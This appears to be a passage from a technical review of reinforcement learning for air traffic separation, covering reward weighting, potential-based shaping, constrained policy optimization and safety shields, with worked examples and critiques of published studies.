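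The rewards in *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller* (2019) and in D2MAV-A, from Brittain and colleagues, penalize only the two aircraft that lose separation. Each aircraft's reward therefore understates the value of a maneuver. In the earlier example, where a speed change carries a penalty of 0.01, the change has to cut the risk by more than one percentage point to benefit the aircraft that makes it. The threshold would be half a point if both aircraft's rewards were added together, because the change protects both. Each aircraft also gets the highest reward when the other one maneuvers.

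Sharing the reward across the whole sector corrects this, but the training algorithm then can't attribute a penalty to the aircraft whose action caused it. The traffic count used by Murthy and colleagues is a partial compromise. Each aircraft has its own reward, which is reduced when the aircraft enters a crowded altitude, even if there is no conflict yet.

### Setting the weights

Multiplying every term in the reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, so only the ratios between terms matter. The NMAC penalty is 100 in Aziz and Wei's reward and 1 in the New York study's, but this does not make the first reward a hundred times stricter. Aziz and Wei also give a bonus every second for flying close to the preferred speed. They don't state its size, but their training returns of 75 to 83, with a discount factor of 0.99, are consistent with about 1 per second. At that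 rate, the discounted bonus over an entire flight could total at most about 100, roughly the same as the NMAC penalty.

| Reward | Violation | Proximity | Maneuvers | Time, progress or other aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense-airspace method | NMAC within 150 m, weight not given | Exponential | Squared turn rate, plus a charge per advisory | Progress to destination, in the multi-aircraft version |
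| Osipychev and colleagues | −100 within 1,000 m | None | None | +100 for rejoining the route, −10 for missing it |
| Brittain and colleagues, New York | −1 for an NMAC | Up to −0.085, zero at 1,000 m | −0.001 for speed, −0.01 for altitude | −0.001 per 4 seconds |
| Li and colleagues | −1 within 0.2 km, −0.5 within 10 km | None | None | +1 for arrival, −0.001 or −0.01 per step, and a distance cost in the formulas |
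| Murthy and colleagues | −0.1 per neighbor within 150 m | Falls to zero at 2.5 km | Each climb costs 0.05 more than the last | Noise, from 0 to −1 |
| Aziz and Wei | −100 for an NMAC | Grows as the time to loss of separation shortens, then with closeness | None | Bonus for preferred speed |

Anyone reusing a published reward should first calculate its value in a few simple situations. Besides the unit problem in the New York formula, Aziz and Wei put a minus sign before a constant that is already −100. Murthy and colleagues print a positive noise term, which would reward the loudest altitude, although their aircraft clearly learned to avoid it.

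Murthy and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence about weights. They simulated 136 aircraft over South Austin, Texas, at five altitudes from 1,000 to 3,000 feet, and weighted the separation, noise and energy terms, with the weights adding up to 1. They trained a new policy for each setting and tested it in 100 episodes of the training scenario. With all the weight on separation, aircraft spread evenly across the five altitudes. With a little weight on noise, aircraft flew high, came down to avoid conflicts and climbed again. With a separation weight of 0.8 or less, they stayed at 3,000 feet despite persistent conflicts, and losses of separation increased.

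How much a weight of 0.8 favors safety depends on the sizes of the terms being weighted, which differ. Before weighting, a neighbor 1,325 meters away adds a penalty of 0.05, while descending from 3,000 to 2,500 feet adds about 0.18 for noise, according to the study's noise model. If the lower level is empty, descending is worthwhile only when the separation weight is above 0.78. This calculation ignores the time needed to climb back, but it shows why the change can come at such a high weight.

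The same experiments come closest to an ablation, which removes one reward term to observe its effect. A policy trained only on energy never changed altitude, and one trained only on noise went straight to the top level. Noise and energy conflicted throughout, but separation was compatible with a modest weight on either. Methods with an explicit separation constraint instead adjust a penalty automatically during training.

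### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Adding a term to a reward usually changes which policy is best. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified a kind of term that does not. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state a number. At every step from state *s* to state *s′*, add

*F* = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount. Their theorem states that the optimal policy for the new reward is also optimal for the old one.

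Over three steps, the added terms have a discounted sum of

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)].

The terms in Φ(*s*₁) and Φ(*s*₂) cancel, which leaves γ³Φ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₀). If the run ends at *s*₃ and the potential there is zero, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains, which depends on where the aircraft started and not on what it did.

For example, suppose the discount is 0.9 and the potential gets more negative as an intruder gets closer. An aircraft's potential starts at −0.2. On a wide pass, it goes to −0.1, then −0.05, then 0 at the end. On a close pass, it goes to −0.5, then −0.8, then 0 at the end.

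| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide pass | 0.11 | 0.055 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Close pass | −0.25 | −0.22 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The close pass receives a larger penalty at first, but the last step cancels the difference. If the designer instead added the potential of each new state as a penalty, the total would be about 0.15 for the wide pass and 1.22 for the close pass. The last step would not cancel this difference, so it could change which route is best.

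Potential-based shaping can still speed up learning, because the aircraft gets a signal at the first step, before the outcome. It can also help a planner that looks only a few steps ahead. After two steps, the wide pass has a sum of 0.16 and the close pass −0.45, so a two-step planner would choose the wide pass. The effect of shaping on NMACs was measured for Taye's planner, which belongs with the methods for blocking unsafe actions.

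The guarantee no longer holds if the program ends a run at the closest point but leaves the potential there at −0.8, because the shaping penalty is never offset and acts as an ordinary penalty. The theorem also assumes one decision-maker in a fixed environment. When many aircraft learn together, shaping may affect which of several workable patterns they settle into.

Most of the proximity terms in published rewards are ordinary penalties, so the theorem does not cover them. One term in the multi-aircraft version of the dense-airspace method penalizes any increase in distance to the destination and rewards any decrease. This term is potential-based if the discount is 1. With a lower discount, it also adds a small penalty for every step spent far from the destination. The theorem also implies that potential-based shaping cannot correct a flawed reward. If the best policy under the original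 reward causes an NMAC to avoid a penalty of 0.01, it will still be the best policy after shaping.

### How bad weights show in flight

Aircraft that can hover may avoid penalties by staying in place. The per-step penalty in the New York study discourages this, but discounting limits its effect. At 0.001 per step and a discount of 0.99, the total penalty for holding forever is only 0.1, so holding is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of an NMAC by more than ten percentage points. Aziz and Wei had to remove any aircraft more than 20 minutes late, because hovering could otherwise keep a simulation from ending. Bonuses can also encourage waiting if an aircraft receives them repeatedly for the same achievement. *Decentralized Coordination of Autonomous Traffic Through Advanced Air Mobility Corridors* (2026) gives its goal bonus only once, when an aircraft first arrives.

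Flight times can reveal loitering that a success rate doesn't show. Li and colleagues state a speed of 800 km/h and 30 seconds per step, so an aircraft would take 60 steps to cross their 400 km square. Their successful flights averaged 258 steps even in light traffic. Either the controlled aircraft flew very slowly or wandered, or a step was shorter than stated.

The original table in the dense-airspace method led to long detours. Its reward covers one intruder and has no term for reaching the destination. With several intruders, the system looks up each action's score against each intruder and picks the action with the highest minimum score. In 5,000-second simulations of a 10 by 10 km area with 60 takeoffs per square kilometer per hour, aircraft flew 7.7 times the direct distance and had 92 NMACs per 1,000 flight hours, compared with 86 without any avoidance system.

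The researchers then trained a neural network to correct the table's scores, using a reward that accounts for several intruders and progress toward the destination. The best version reduced the distance flown to 1.6 times the direct route and NMACs to 17 per 1,000 flight hours. At 40 takeoffs, the distance ratio fell from 3.1 to 1.4 and NMACs from 8 to 5. These results are good evidence that long detours in dense traffic cause further encounters. They don't isolate the effect of the destination terms, because the network also received information about several intruders at once.

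The opposite failure is to accept danger to save time. Aziz and Wei trained networks with one, two and three layers on the same reward and tested each in 1,000 episodes with three sets of trained weights. The three-layer network kept aircraft within 10 knots of their preferred speed most often, 72 percent of the time, but also had the most NMACs, 0.037 per episode. The one-layer network kept aircraft within that range 70 percent of the time and had 0.002 NMACs per episode. Aziz and Wei suggest that training may have favored the speed bonus, which the deeper network received almost constantly, over avoiding the rare conflict penalties, or that this network may simply have needed more training.

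### What no weighting guarantees

A reward determines which policy is best, but training may not find that policy, especially when the penalized events are rare. If an NMAC occurs once in 100,000 steps, a penalty of 100 averages only 0.001 per step, and the algorithm has few examples to learn from.

Li and colleagues show how much can vary under a single reward. Their diffusion-based method starts with random scores for the 27 possible actions and removes the randomness in ten steps, guided by learned estimates of each action's value. It can retain several good solutions to a conflict, such as climbing while turning left or slowing down without changing altitude. In training, traffic increased in stages from 3 intruders to 36, and the separation minimum rose from 4.5 to 10 km.

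The diffusion-based method and four other algorithms were trained on the same reward and compared using 1,000 test flights among 48 intruders. Near mid-air collisions (NMACs) ended 1.2 percent of flights with the diffusion-based method, 3.0 percent with the next best and 6.4 percent with PPO. Losses of separation occurred in 2.8, 7.2 and 10.7 percent of flights, respectively. Yet PPO had earned the highest reward during training, about −80 compared with −110 for the diffusion-based method. Selecting the policy by training reward would therefore have favored PPO, which had about five times as many NMACs as the diffusion-based method.

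The overall failure rates of these two policies were much closer, at 5.9 and 6.7 percent. Most of the diffusion-based method's failures were flights that ran out of time, which is far less dangerous than an NMAC. The study's ablations removed parts of the algorithm, not individual reward terms. Replacing the diffusion policy with a conventional one raised the NMAC rate to 6.4 percent. Training without the staged increase raised it to 2.9 percent, but the stages changed the traffic and the separation minimum together, so this result doesn't separate their effects.

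A policy can still lose separation even when its reward has no competing aims. Murthy and colleagues trained a policy on 20 randomized traffic scenarios with all the weight on separation, and it averaged about one loss of separation per scenario. A policy with 5 percent of the weight on noise averaged 4.3 losses per scenario across the same set, although differences in training may explain part of the gap. A simple rule that made aircraft wait their turn at each intersection had no losses, because it never let conflicting streams cross together, but it led to an average of 93 seconds of hovering. Osipychev and colleagues likewise concluded that their policy, which had a 2 percent failure rate, needed a separate safety layer.

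## Training under an explicit separation constraint

Under an explicit separation constraint, the designer sets an acceptable rate of separation losses, and the training program adjusts the penalty for each loss until the policy meets that rate. If the designer sets the penalty directly, they learn only after training how many losses the policy produces.

### The constrained Markov decision process

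A constrained Markov decision process is an ordinary one with two additions: a cost, *c(s, a)*, and a limit on that cost, *d*. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, state the problem as:

maximize *J_R(π)* subject to *J_C(π) ≤ d*

Here *J_R* is the expected discounted return and *J_C* is the expected discounted cost. The simplest cost for aircraft is 1 for a loss of separation and 0 otherwise. If we ignore discounting, a limit of 0.01 on *J_C* then allows about one loss of separation per hundred flights.

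An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two policies under a cost limit of 8. The first earns a reward of 90 at a cost of 12, and the second earns 70 at a cost of 5. Ordinary reinforcement learning favors the first, but only the second meets the limit. A fixed penalty per unit of cost would also select the second if the penalty is above 20/7, or about 2.86. A penalty of 2.8 would select the policy that breaks the limit, and the designer has no way to tell from the problem beforehand where the threshold lies.

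Mixing the two policies does better than using either alone. Using the first policy on three flights in seven brings the average cost to exactly 8 and the average reward to 78.6. The best solution to a constrained problem can therefore be partly random, and its average cost often equals the limit. For aircraft, this means that two identical encounters might be handled differently, one of them with more risk, because the constraint limits only the average cost.

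### Turning the limit into a penalty

Most algorithms handle the limit by charging for cost above it. With λ as the charge, or Lagrange multiplier, the combined objective is:

*L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)*, with λ ≥ 0

Let a policy's score be the smallest value of *L* that any λ gives it. If the policy's cost is above the limit, *L* keeps falling as λ grows, so the score is negative infinity. If the cost is below the limit, *L* is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the reward. The policy with the highest score is therefore the best one that meets the limit. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, explain that under fairly mild conditions the order can be reversed, by finding the policy with the highest *L* for each λ and then choosing the λ that makes this highest value smallest.

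For a fixed λ, the term λ*d* is a constant, so the best policy is the one that maximizes the ordinary return for the reward *r* − λ*c*. Any standard algorithm can look for it. The slope of *L* with respect to λ is *d* − *J_C*, and moving downhill with step size α gives the update:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(*J_C* − *d*))

With a limit of 0.01, a measured cost of 0.05 and a step size of 10, λ rises by 10 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.4, for example from 0.6 to 1.0. A speed change with a penalty of 0.01 is worth making when it lowers the risk of a loss of separation by more than 0.01/λ, so this threshold falls from 1.7 percentage points to 1. If the cost in the next batch of flights is 0.005, λ drops by 0.05, to 0.95, and the threshold rises slightly.

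This update is erratic because losses of separation are rare. When the true loss rate is 1 percent, 37 percent of 100-flight batches contain no losses. After each such batch, λ falls by 0.1 even though the policy only just meets the constraint.

The multiplier also reacts late, rising only after violations have occurred. The policy then takes further updates to respond, by which time λ may be too high. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting oscillation as a widely recognized problem even with a single multiplier. One remedy is a PID controller, which sets λ from the current violation, its trend and the accumulated total. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of outside disturbances and reports less oscillation in simulation.

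### What the limit applies to

A limit on expected cost applies to the average over all flights, so a policy can meet it while some flights have a near mid-air collision (NMAC). For example, with 80 losses of separation in 10,000 flights, the average cost is 0.008, which is within a limit of 0.01. But the cost is 1 at any distance below the separation minimum, so all 80 could be NMACs.

Grading the cost by severity doesn't solve this. Suppose the cost is the depth of the intrusion in miles, with a 5-mile minimum and a limit of 0.01 miles per flight. Over 1,000 flights, the limit allows 10 miles of intrusion in total. Two near mid-air collisions (NMACs), each an intrusion of almost 5 miles, would stay within that total, and so would a hundred passes at 4.9 miles.

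The average can also hide where the losses occur. If 9,000 of the 10,000 flights were in light traffic and had no losses, the other 1,000 lost separation 8 percent of the time. Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, found this effect in simulated air-strike planning, where the constraints concern matters such as aircraft survival and fuel reserves rather than separation. A learner with a constraint on its average violation rate could satisfy it and still have a violation rate almost four times the 5 percent limit in a single scenario. In their worked example, enforcing the limit in every scenario lowers the mean reward from 0.80 to 0.55, because the planner has to stand down in half of the cases, which an aircraft already in flight can't do.

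A limit on the probability of violation caps the share of flights that ever lose separation. It can be written as a limit on expected cost by assigning a cost of 1 to the first loss and ending the run there, but discounting then loosens the limit. With a discount factor of 0.99 per 12-second step, a loss 14 minutes into the flight counts as only 0.49, so a nominal limit of 1 percent would allow about 2 percent of flights to lose separation at that point. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) instead limits the probability of a high cost.

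Another way to bound the probability of losing separation is to enlarge the separation distance. *Plan-and-Avoid* (2026), a paper on coordinating aircraft trajectories, adds a buffer for position error. If the estimated distance is always more than 5.5 miles, the true distance can fall to 5 miles only when the error exceeds half a mile. If the probability of such an error is 0.1 percent, the probability of losing separation is at most 0.1 percent. The bound covers errors in the estimated positions and holds only if the aircraft keep to the larger distance.

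The strictest constraints apply in every state, and the separation minimum is one of them. Kushwaha and colleagues include collision avoidance in this category and note that designers often enforce such constraints with an external filter because the constraints are hard to learn. A network can also be trained to return a separate multiplier for each state, which raises the weight on the constraint only in dangerous states. The 2026 paper on multiplier networks found that this makes the oscillation worse, and adds a quadratic penalty to dampen it.

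### Constrained Policy Optimization

The plain Lagrangian method promises a policy within the limit only once training has settled. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), from Achiam and colleagues, aims to stay near the limit at every update. It works from the cost advantage of an action, which is how much the action raises the expected future cost compared with the policy's average in the same state. Each update has four steps:

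1. Fly a batch of simulated flights with the current policy, measure its cost, and estimate the reward and cost advantages.
2. Find the new policy with the largest estimated gain in reward, subject to two conditions: the current cost plus the estimated change must stay within the limit, and the new policy must stay close to the old one. The permitted region around the old policy is the trust region.
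3. Check the result against the sampled data, and shrink the step until it satisfies both conditions.
4. If no policy in the trust region meets the limit, ignore the reward and make an update that only reduces the cost.

Suppose the limit is 0.01, the current cost is 0.008, and a full step would add an estimated 0.005. The full step would bring the cost to 0.013 and half the step to 0.0105, both too high, but a quarter of the step gives 0.00925, which is within the limit. A plain Lagrangian method with a low λ would take the full step, measure 0.013 in the next batch, and only then raise λ, by 0.03 with the step size used above. CPO also has multipliers, but it computes new ones for each update.

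Achiam and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated robots. In one task, the robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe zone. CPO kept the cost close to the limit, while the plain Lagrangian method often overshot or overcorrected. They also tried fixed penalties on a four-legged robot. A penalty of 1 led to very large violations, and with a penalty of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

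CPO's formal guarantee is much weaker than this record. The cost after an update can exceed the limit by up to √(2δ)γε/(1−γ)², where δ is the size of the trust region and ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the permitted excess is 14, which makes the guarantee useless for a limit of 0.01 losses per flight. Sampling is also a problem, because CPO estimates the cost from the same kind of batches that make λ erratic. Achiam and colleagues recommend adding to the cost the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon, which makes the signal less sparse. The equivalent for aircraft would be to include some predicted conflicts in the cost as well as actual losses.

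### Constraints that link many aircraft

A sector with 30 aircraft has 435 pairs, and each pair must stay separated. Guo and colleagues decided against constrained learning because, they argued, the large set of constraints coupling the aircraft would make training intractable. They made this argument in one sentence and did not test it. Instead, they built a module that corrects a trained policy's decisions in flight.

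The usual solution is to give each aircraft its own cost and limit, which reduces 435 constraints to 30. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) presents the general form, a constrained Markov game in which all agents share one reward and each must keep its own expected cost below its limit. Gu and colleagues extended both CPO and the Lagrangian method to this setting and tested them on simulated robots. In their version of CPO, the agents update one after another in small steps, so each can estimate the effect on its own cost without knowing what the others' new policies will be.

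This makes training tractable, but each aircraft's safety still depends on what the others do. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that agents can be safe individually and still create a hazard together, as when two drivers cross an unmarked junction without seeing each other. Kushwaha and colleagues add that collision avoidance doesn't split into separate costs, because it depends on the positions of several agents at once. Individual costs, like individual penalties, also fail to penalize an aircraft that pushes two others together. The limit is easy to misread because it applies to each aircraft. With 45 aircraft, a limit of 1 percent each allows an average of 0.45 aircraft per run to lose separation, or roughly one pair in every four or five runs.

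*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) keeps the shared cost but divides it among the agents according to how strongly each one's action affected the violation. It scales the shares so that their average equals the shared cost. If two aircraft incur a shared cost of 0.4 and one had three times the influence of the other, their shares are 0.6 and 0.2. Equal shares can leave a team stuck because they also discourage the agents that acted correctly. The method improved on constrained baselines in carrying a shared load, navigation and networked traffic control, but it needs a simulator that can trace a violation back through the equations of motion to each action. Nobody has yet shown that it works for aircraft separation.

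### Routing around climate-sensitive airspace

Individual costs fit best when an aircraft's compliance with its constraint depends only on its own route. *Aircraft Trajectory Planning for Climate Hotspot Avoidance Considering Air Traffic Complexity* (Baneshi, Cerezo Magaña and colleagues, 2024) uses a constrained Markov game for such a case. The constraint is to avoid areas where emissions have a strong warming effect, not to keep aircraft separated. Other traffic affects the shared reward, which is the reduction in a complexity score based on how long aircraft spend in the same block of airspace with different headings, speeds or flight phases.

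The study used about 6,000 flights over Europe from one afternoon in December 2018, divided into sets of 90 to 120. Each aircraft could change its altitude by 2,000 feet or its speed by Mach 0.03, and the change applied to its whole trajectory. Entering a fictitious hotspot incurred a cost of 10, and the cost limit was 0 for every aircraft.

Over 100 test sets, the constrained policy reduced hotspot violations by 84.2 percent and complexity by 49.9 percent compared with the original flight plans. A policy trained only to avoid hotspots cut violations by 98.1 percent but increased complexity by 12.3 percent. One trained only to reduce complexity cut violations by 33.3 percent and complexity by 46.9 percent. The constrained policy is the best compromise, but it did not meet the limit of 0, since about a sixth of the violations remained.

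The multiplier formula may be part of the reason. Measured costs can't be negative, so with a limit of 0 the usual update would keep raising λ until the violations stopped. The published formula uses the cost advantage instead of the measured cost. The advantage averages zero under the current policy, so λ would barely move, and the constraint would act much like a fixed penalty. The formula could be an error in the paper that isn't in the code.

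### Rerouting around thunderstorms

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with MAF-Net for Safe Trajectory Planning*, applied individual costs to separation itself. They simulated aircraft flying at 400 knots on a single flight level, in an area of 200 by 200 nautical miles, with a 5-mile separation minimum. Storm cells with radii of 10 to 25 miles moved through the area at 50 to 90 knots. Each aircraft could turn by up to 30 degrees every 12 seconds, and a run lasted at most 30 minutes.

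The reward has five weights:

- −0.5 for extra distance
- −1 for heading changes, scaled so that a 30-degree turn counts as 1
- −10 for a loss of separation from another aircraft
- −8 for coming too close to a storm
- +10 for reaching the exit

The discount factor is 0.95 per step, which is low for this task. A loss of separation five minutes ahead is discounted to a penalty of only 2.8, so a 30-degree turn made now has to lower the risk by 36 percentage points to be worthwhile on the reward alone.

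Training combines this reward with a separation constraint. The original problem limits the probability that any aircraft ever gets too close to another aircraft or a storm. The version used for learning limits each aircraft's expected total cost, which is a weaker requirement. Pang and colleagues call their method CPO, but their formulas are those of a plain Lagrangian method, with no trust region and no check on each update. The published training procedure has no step that changes the Lagrange multiplier λ, and the table of settings doesn't give its value. If λ was constant, the constraint was a second fixed penalty added to the −10.

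The constrained learner is a multi-agent version of DDPG, an algorithm whose network outputs a heading change rather than choosing one from a list. Like D2MAV-A, it uses centralized training with decentralized execution. A pre-trained action filter, MAF-Net, can be added between the policy and the aircraft. It divides headings into 12 sectors of 30 degrees each and covers the 30 miles ahead. Fixed rules label a heading unsafe if it leads to a loss of separation from an aircraft or storm, desired if it is safe and within 30 degrees of the exit, and undesired if it is safe but points elsewhere. MAF-Net learned from these labels to change an unsafe heading to the nearest safe one, leave a desired heading alone and penalize an undesired one.

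The filter makes exploration safer during training but doesn't guarantee safety. The program adds random exploration noise after the filter, so an aircraft can still fly a heading that the filter has just ruled out. The noise starts with a standard deviation of 1 and falls to 0.03. If 1 stands for a full 30-degree turn, which the paper doesn't specify, early noise would often push an aircraft into the next sector.

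Pang and colleagues tested each method in 100 runs per setting. The table gives the rates of lost separation from aircraft and from storms, followed by the share that reached the exit.

| Method | 4 aircraft | 6 aircraft | 8 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree planner (no learning) | 6% / 1% / 93% | 12% / 1% / 87% | 17% / 1% / 82% |
| DDPG | 0% / 3% / 97% | 2% / 8% / 90% | 1% / 15% / 84% |
| Constrained learner | 0% / 1% / 99% | 0% / 2% / 98% | 0% / 5% / 95% |
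| Constrained learner with filter | 0% / 0% / 100% | 0% / 1% / 99% | 0% / 1% / 99% |

The constrained learner had no losses of separation between aircraft even without the filter, so the filter's only measured gain was in storm avoidance. With eight aircraft, the storm incursion rate fell from 5 percent without the filter to 1 percent with it, a difference that could be chance in 100 runs. Zero losses of separation in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. The study didn't count near mid-air collisions.

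The constraint's own contribution is unknown, because DDPG lacks the constraint but also differs from the constrained learner in its multi-agent structure, and the study includes no version of the learner without the constraint. The learner also did not reliably meet the study's risk threshold of 1 percent. Its combined rate was 2 percent with six aircraft and 5 percent with eight. In training, it reached the threshold after about 4,000 episodes but occasionally exceeded it after 14,000. With the filter, it reached the threshold after 3,000 episodes and stayed within it.

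Most of the filter's benefit in training seems to come from changing unsafe headings to safe ones. A version that did only this learned in about 1,000 episodes. A version that only penalized undesired headings took about 4,000 and violated storm separation 8 percent of the time, more often than the learner with no filter.

A further test increased the number of aircraft to 45 and the area to 600 miles square, and 99 percent of the aircraft reached the exit. The density was 1.25 aircraft per 10,000 square miles, down from 2 in the test with eight aircraft. Crossing 600 miles at 400 knots takes 90 minutes, three times the stated maximum for a run, so either the routes were short or the runs were longer than stated. Like D2MAV-A's test with 100 aircraft, this test shows that the policy can handle more aircraft but doesn't show that it can handle denser traffic.

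Position noise had a larger effect. Pang and colleagues multiplied each step's movement by a random factor, which shifts an aircraft along its path but not sideways. At a noise level of 0.5, or about 0.7 miles per 12-second step, the filtered policy lost separation from aircraft in 1.5 percent of cases and from storms in 3 percent. At a level of 1, the rates were 7.5 and 17.5 percent, and only 75 percent reached the exit. Level 1 is a severe test because errors of 1.3 miles per step add up to a standard deviation of nearly 7 miles in five minutes. The aircraft rate also rose unevenly, with 3 percent at a level of 0.4 and 1 percent at 0.6, which suggests that differences of a point or two in this study mean little.

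The paper's reported results do not fully agree. With the filter and no position noise, the noise test gives rates of 1 percent for aircraft and 0 for storms, while the main comparison with eight aircraft gives 0 for aircraft and 1 percent for storms. According to the text, every aircraft reached the exit in the 200-mile area, but the table for that test gives 99 percent. These differences are about one run in a hundred, but the differences in flight distance are larger. With the full filter, flights average 8 percent longer than the direct route in the test of the filter's components and 33 percent longer in the noise test with the noise set to zero.

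## Blocking unsafe actions before they are flown

A policy trained with a safety reward or constraint can still choose a dangerous action in an encounter that was rare in training. An action filter, or shield, checks actions just before the aircraft flies them and removes those that would lead to an unsafe state.

### The filter loop

At every decision, a basic filter goes through three steps:

1. Predict where each available action would take the aircraft, and where the intruders could be by then.
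2. Remove every action that leads to an unsafe state.
3. Fly the remaining action with the highest score.

Suppose a policy scores holding speed at 0.9, slowing down at 0.6 and speeding up at 0.2. If holding speed would lead to a loss of separation, the filter removes that action and the aircraft slows down. If all three actions would lead to a loss of separation, the filter is in deadlock and the aircraft needs a fallback.

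Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, set out the conditions under which a filter guarantees safety. The fallback must be able to keep the aircraft within a set of safe states indefinitely. The aircraft must start inside that set, and the filter must replace every action that would take it out. Checking only that the next position is far enough from the intruder doesn't meet these conditions, because the aircraft may arrive there too fast to stay clear of the intruder afterwards.

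### Reachable sets

A forward reachable set contains every state an aircraft could get to within a given time:

*R(s₀, T)* = {*s* : some permitted sequence of actions leads from *s₀* to *s* within time *T*}

A filter can treat an intruder's reachable set as closed airspace, so it doesn't need to predict what the intruder will do. The horizon *T* is difficult to choose because a longer one gives earlier warning but closes more airspace. If an intruder can fly at any speed from 25 to 70 meters per second, its possible positions along a straight path cover 225 meters after 5 seconds and 900 meters after 20.

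A backward reachable set starts from the loss of separation instead. It contains every state from which no permitted action can prevent one. To find it, researchers compute a value function:

*V(s)* = the maximum, over all action sequences, of the smallest distance along the resulting flight

*V(s)* is therefore the closest the two aircraft will come if they avoid each other as well as they can. A state is safe when *V(s)* is at least the required separation, *r*.

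For example, an air taxi is flying at 20 meters per second toward another that is hovering at the same altitude, and it can avoid a collision only by braking at 2 meters per second squared. It needs 20²/(2 × 2) = 100 meters to stop, so *V* is the current distance minus 100. At 240 meters, *V* is 140, which is below the 152-meter limit for a near mid-air collision (NMAC), so an NMAC is already unavoidable even though the aircraft are still well apart.

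For step-by-step decisions, Wang and colleagues give a version of the Bellman equation. With ℓ(*s*) as the current distance minus *r*, it is:

*Q(s, a)* = min{ℓ(*s*), max *Q(s′, a′)*}

This *Q* is the smallest margin anywhere along the flight, so nothing later can offset a violation. With an ordinary *Q*, which adds up rewards, a faster flight can make up for one.

### Barrier-value functions

The simplest way to use *V* is to let the policy fly the aircraft until it reaches the edge of the safe set, then override the policy with the best avoidance action. This interferes as little as possible but produces abrupt corrections, and control can switch back and forth if the policy keeps steering toward the edge. A control barrier function avoids these problems by limiting how fast the aircraft may use up its safety margin.

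Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*, combined the two ideas. Leaving out the worst-case disturbances in their full version, a control barrier-value function is:

*B_γ(s, t)* = the maximum, over action sequences, of the minimum, over times τ from *t* to the horizon, of *e*^(γ(τ−*t*)) ℓ(*s*(τ))

γ is a chosen rate, not the discount factor. The exponential is always positive, so it never changes the sign of the margin, and the safe set is the same for every γ. When γ is zero, the formula gives the ordinary reachability value.

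The filter then picks the action closest to the policy's choice that satisfies *dB/dt* + γ*B* ≥ 0, which means the margin may shrink by at most a fraction γ of itself per second.

In the braking example, with *B* = *V* − 152 and γ = 0.1 per second, the filter does nothing beyond 452 meters if the air taxi is flying at 20 meters per second. At that speed, it requires braking of at least 0.5 meters per second squared at 400 meters, 1.5 at 300 meters, and the full 2 at 252 meters. A switching filter would do nothing until 252 meters and then brake at full strength. Both calculations assume continuous checking. With one decision per second, the aircraft covers 20 meters between checks, so the filter has to test the predicted next state instead of the current one.

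### An urban planner with a shield

Taye, Valenti and colleagues compared a shield with potential-based reward shaping in *Safe and Scalable Real-Time Trajectory Planning Framework for Urban Air Mobility*. Their planner scores each action with a formula and takes the one with the highest score. It has no trained network, so the results are evidence about shields and shaping but only indirect evidence about learned policies.

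Each aircraft chooses among 15 flight-path angles, 15 roll angles and 10 speeds from 25 to 70 meters per second, which makes 2,250 combinations. The angles are closely spaced near zero and reach about 20 degrees either way. For each combination, the planner predicts the aircraft's next states and adds up three terms:

- +200 × 0.999^*d*, where *d* is the distance to the destination
- −(100*t* + 500) × 0.97^*d′* inside an intruder's reachable set, where *d′* is the distance to the source of the penalty
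- a penalty for flying too low

Taye and colleagues don't define *t*. If it is the time ahead, the penalty for entering a reachable set in five seconds is twice the penalty for entering it now, before the distance factor is applied, though one would expect the earlier entry to be penalized more.

The planner estimates each intruder's reachable set from a few simulated flights:

1. Pick random actions from the normal set and simulate where they lead.
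2. Measure how far apart the simulated flights get over time, relative to how far apart they started.
3. Take the logarithm of that ratio and fit a line that lies above the sampled points.
4. Use the line as a bound on how far the real flight can stray from a simulated one.

The line corresponds to a bound of the form *K e^(gt)* times the starting difference. If *K* is 1 and *g* is 0.6 per second, flights that start 1 meter apart can be up to about 20 meters apart after five seconds. Taye and colleagues fit a separate line to each segment of time, which keeps the set from growing larger than necessary. The method is fast enough to run in flight, but the bound holds only with high probability because the method learns from samples.

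The tests used a volume of airspace with a radius of 15 km. Every aircraft flies to a vertiport on the opposite side, so they all pass through the center. This is deliberately harsh, as if all pre-flight planning had failed. The aircraft are identical, there is no wind, and every aircraft knows the others' exact positions. Each setting had 25 runs with random starting points. No version of the planner had an NMAC with 2, 4 or 8 aircraft. The table gives the mean number of NMACs per run at the two higher densities, with the standard deviation in parentheses.

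| Version | 16 aircraft | 32 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline planner | 1.36 (5.12) | 9.96 (10.91) |
| With shield | 1.40 (2.63) | 2.61 (4.76) |
| With shaping | 0.24 (1.20) | 1.48 (3.63) |

With 16 aircraft, the shield did not reduce NMACs. The shielded runs had 35, and the baseline's mean corresponds to 34 in 25 runs. Some of the means depend mostly on a single run. The baseline's standard deviation of 5.12 is possible only if at least 20 of its NMACs happened in one run, and with shaping, all six happened in one run. No shielded run had more than 13. The shield may have prevented a run as bad as the baseline's worst, but it did not make the typical run safer.

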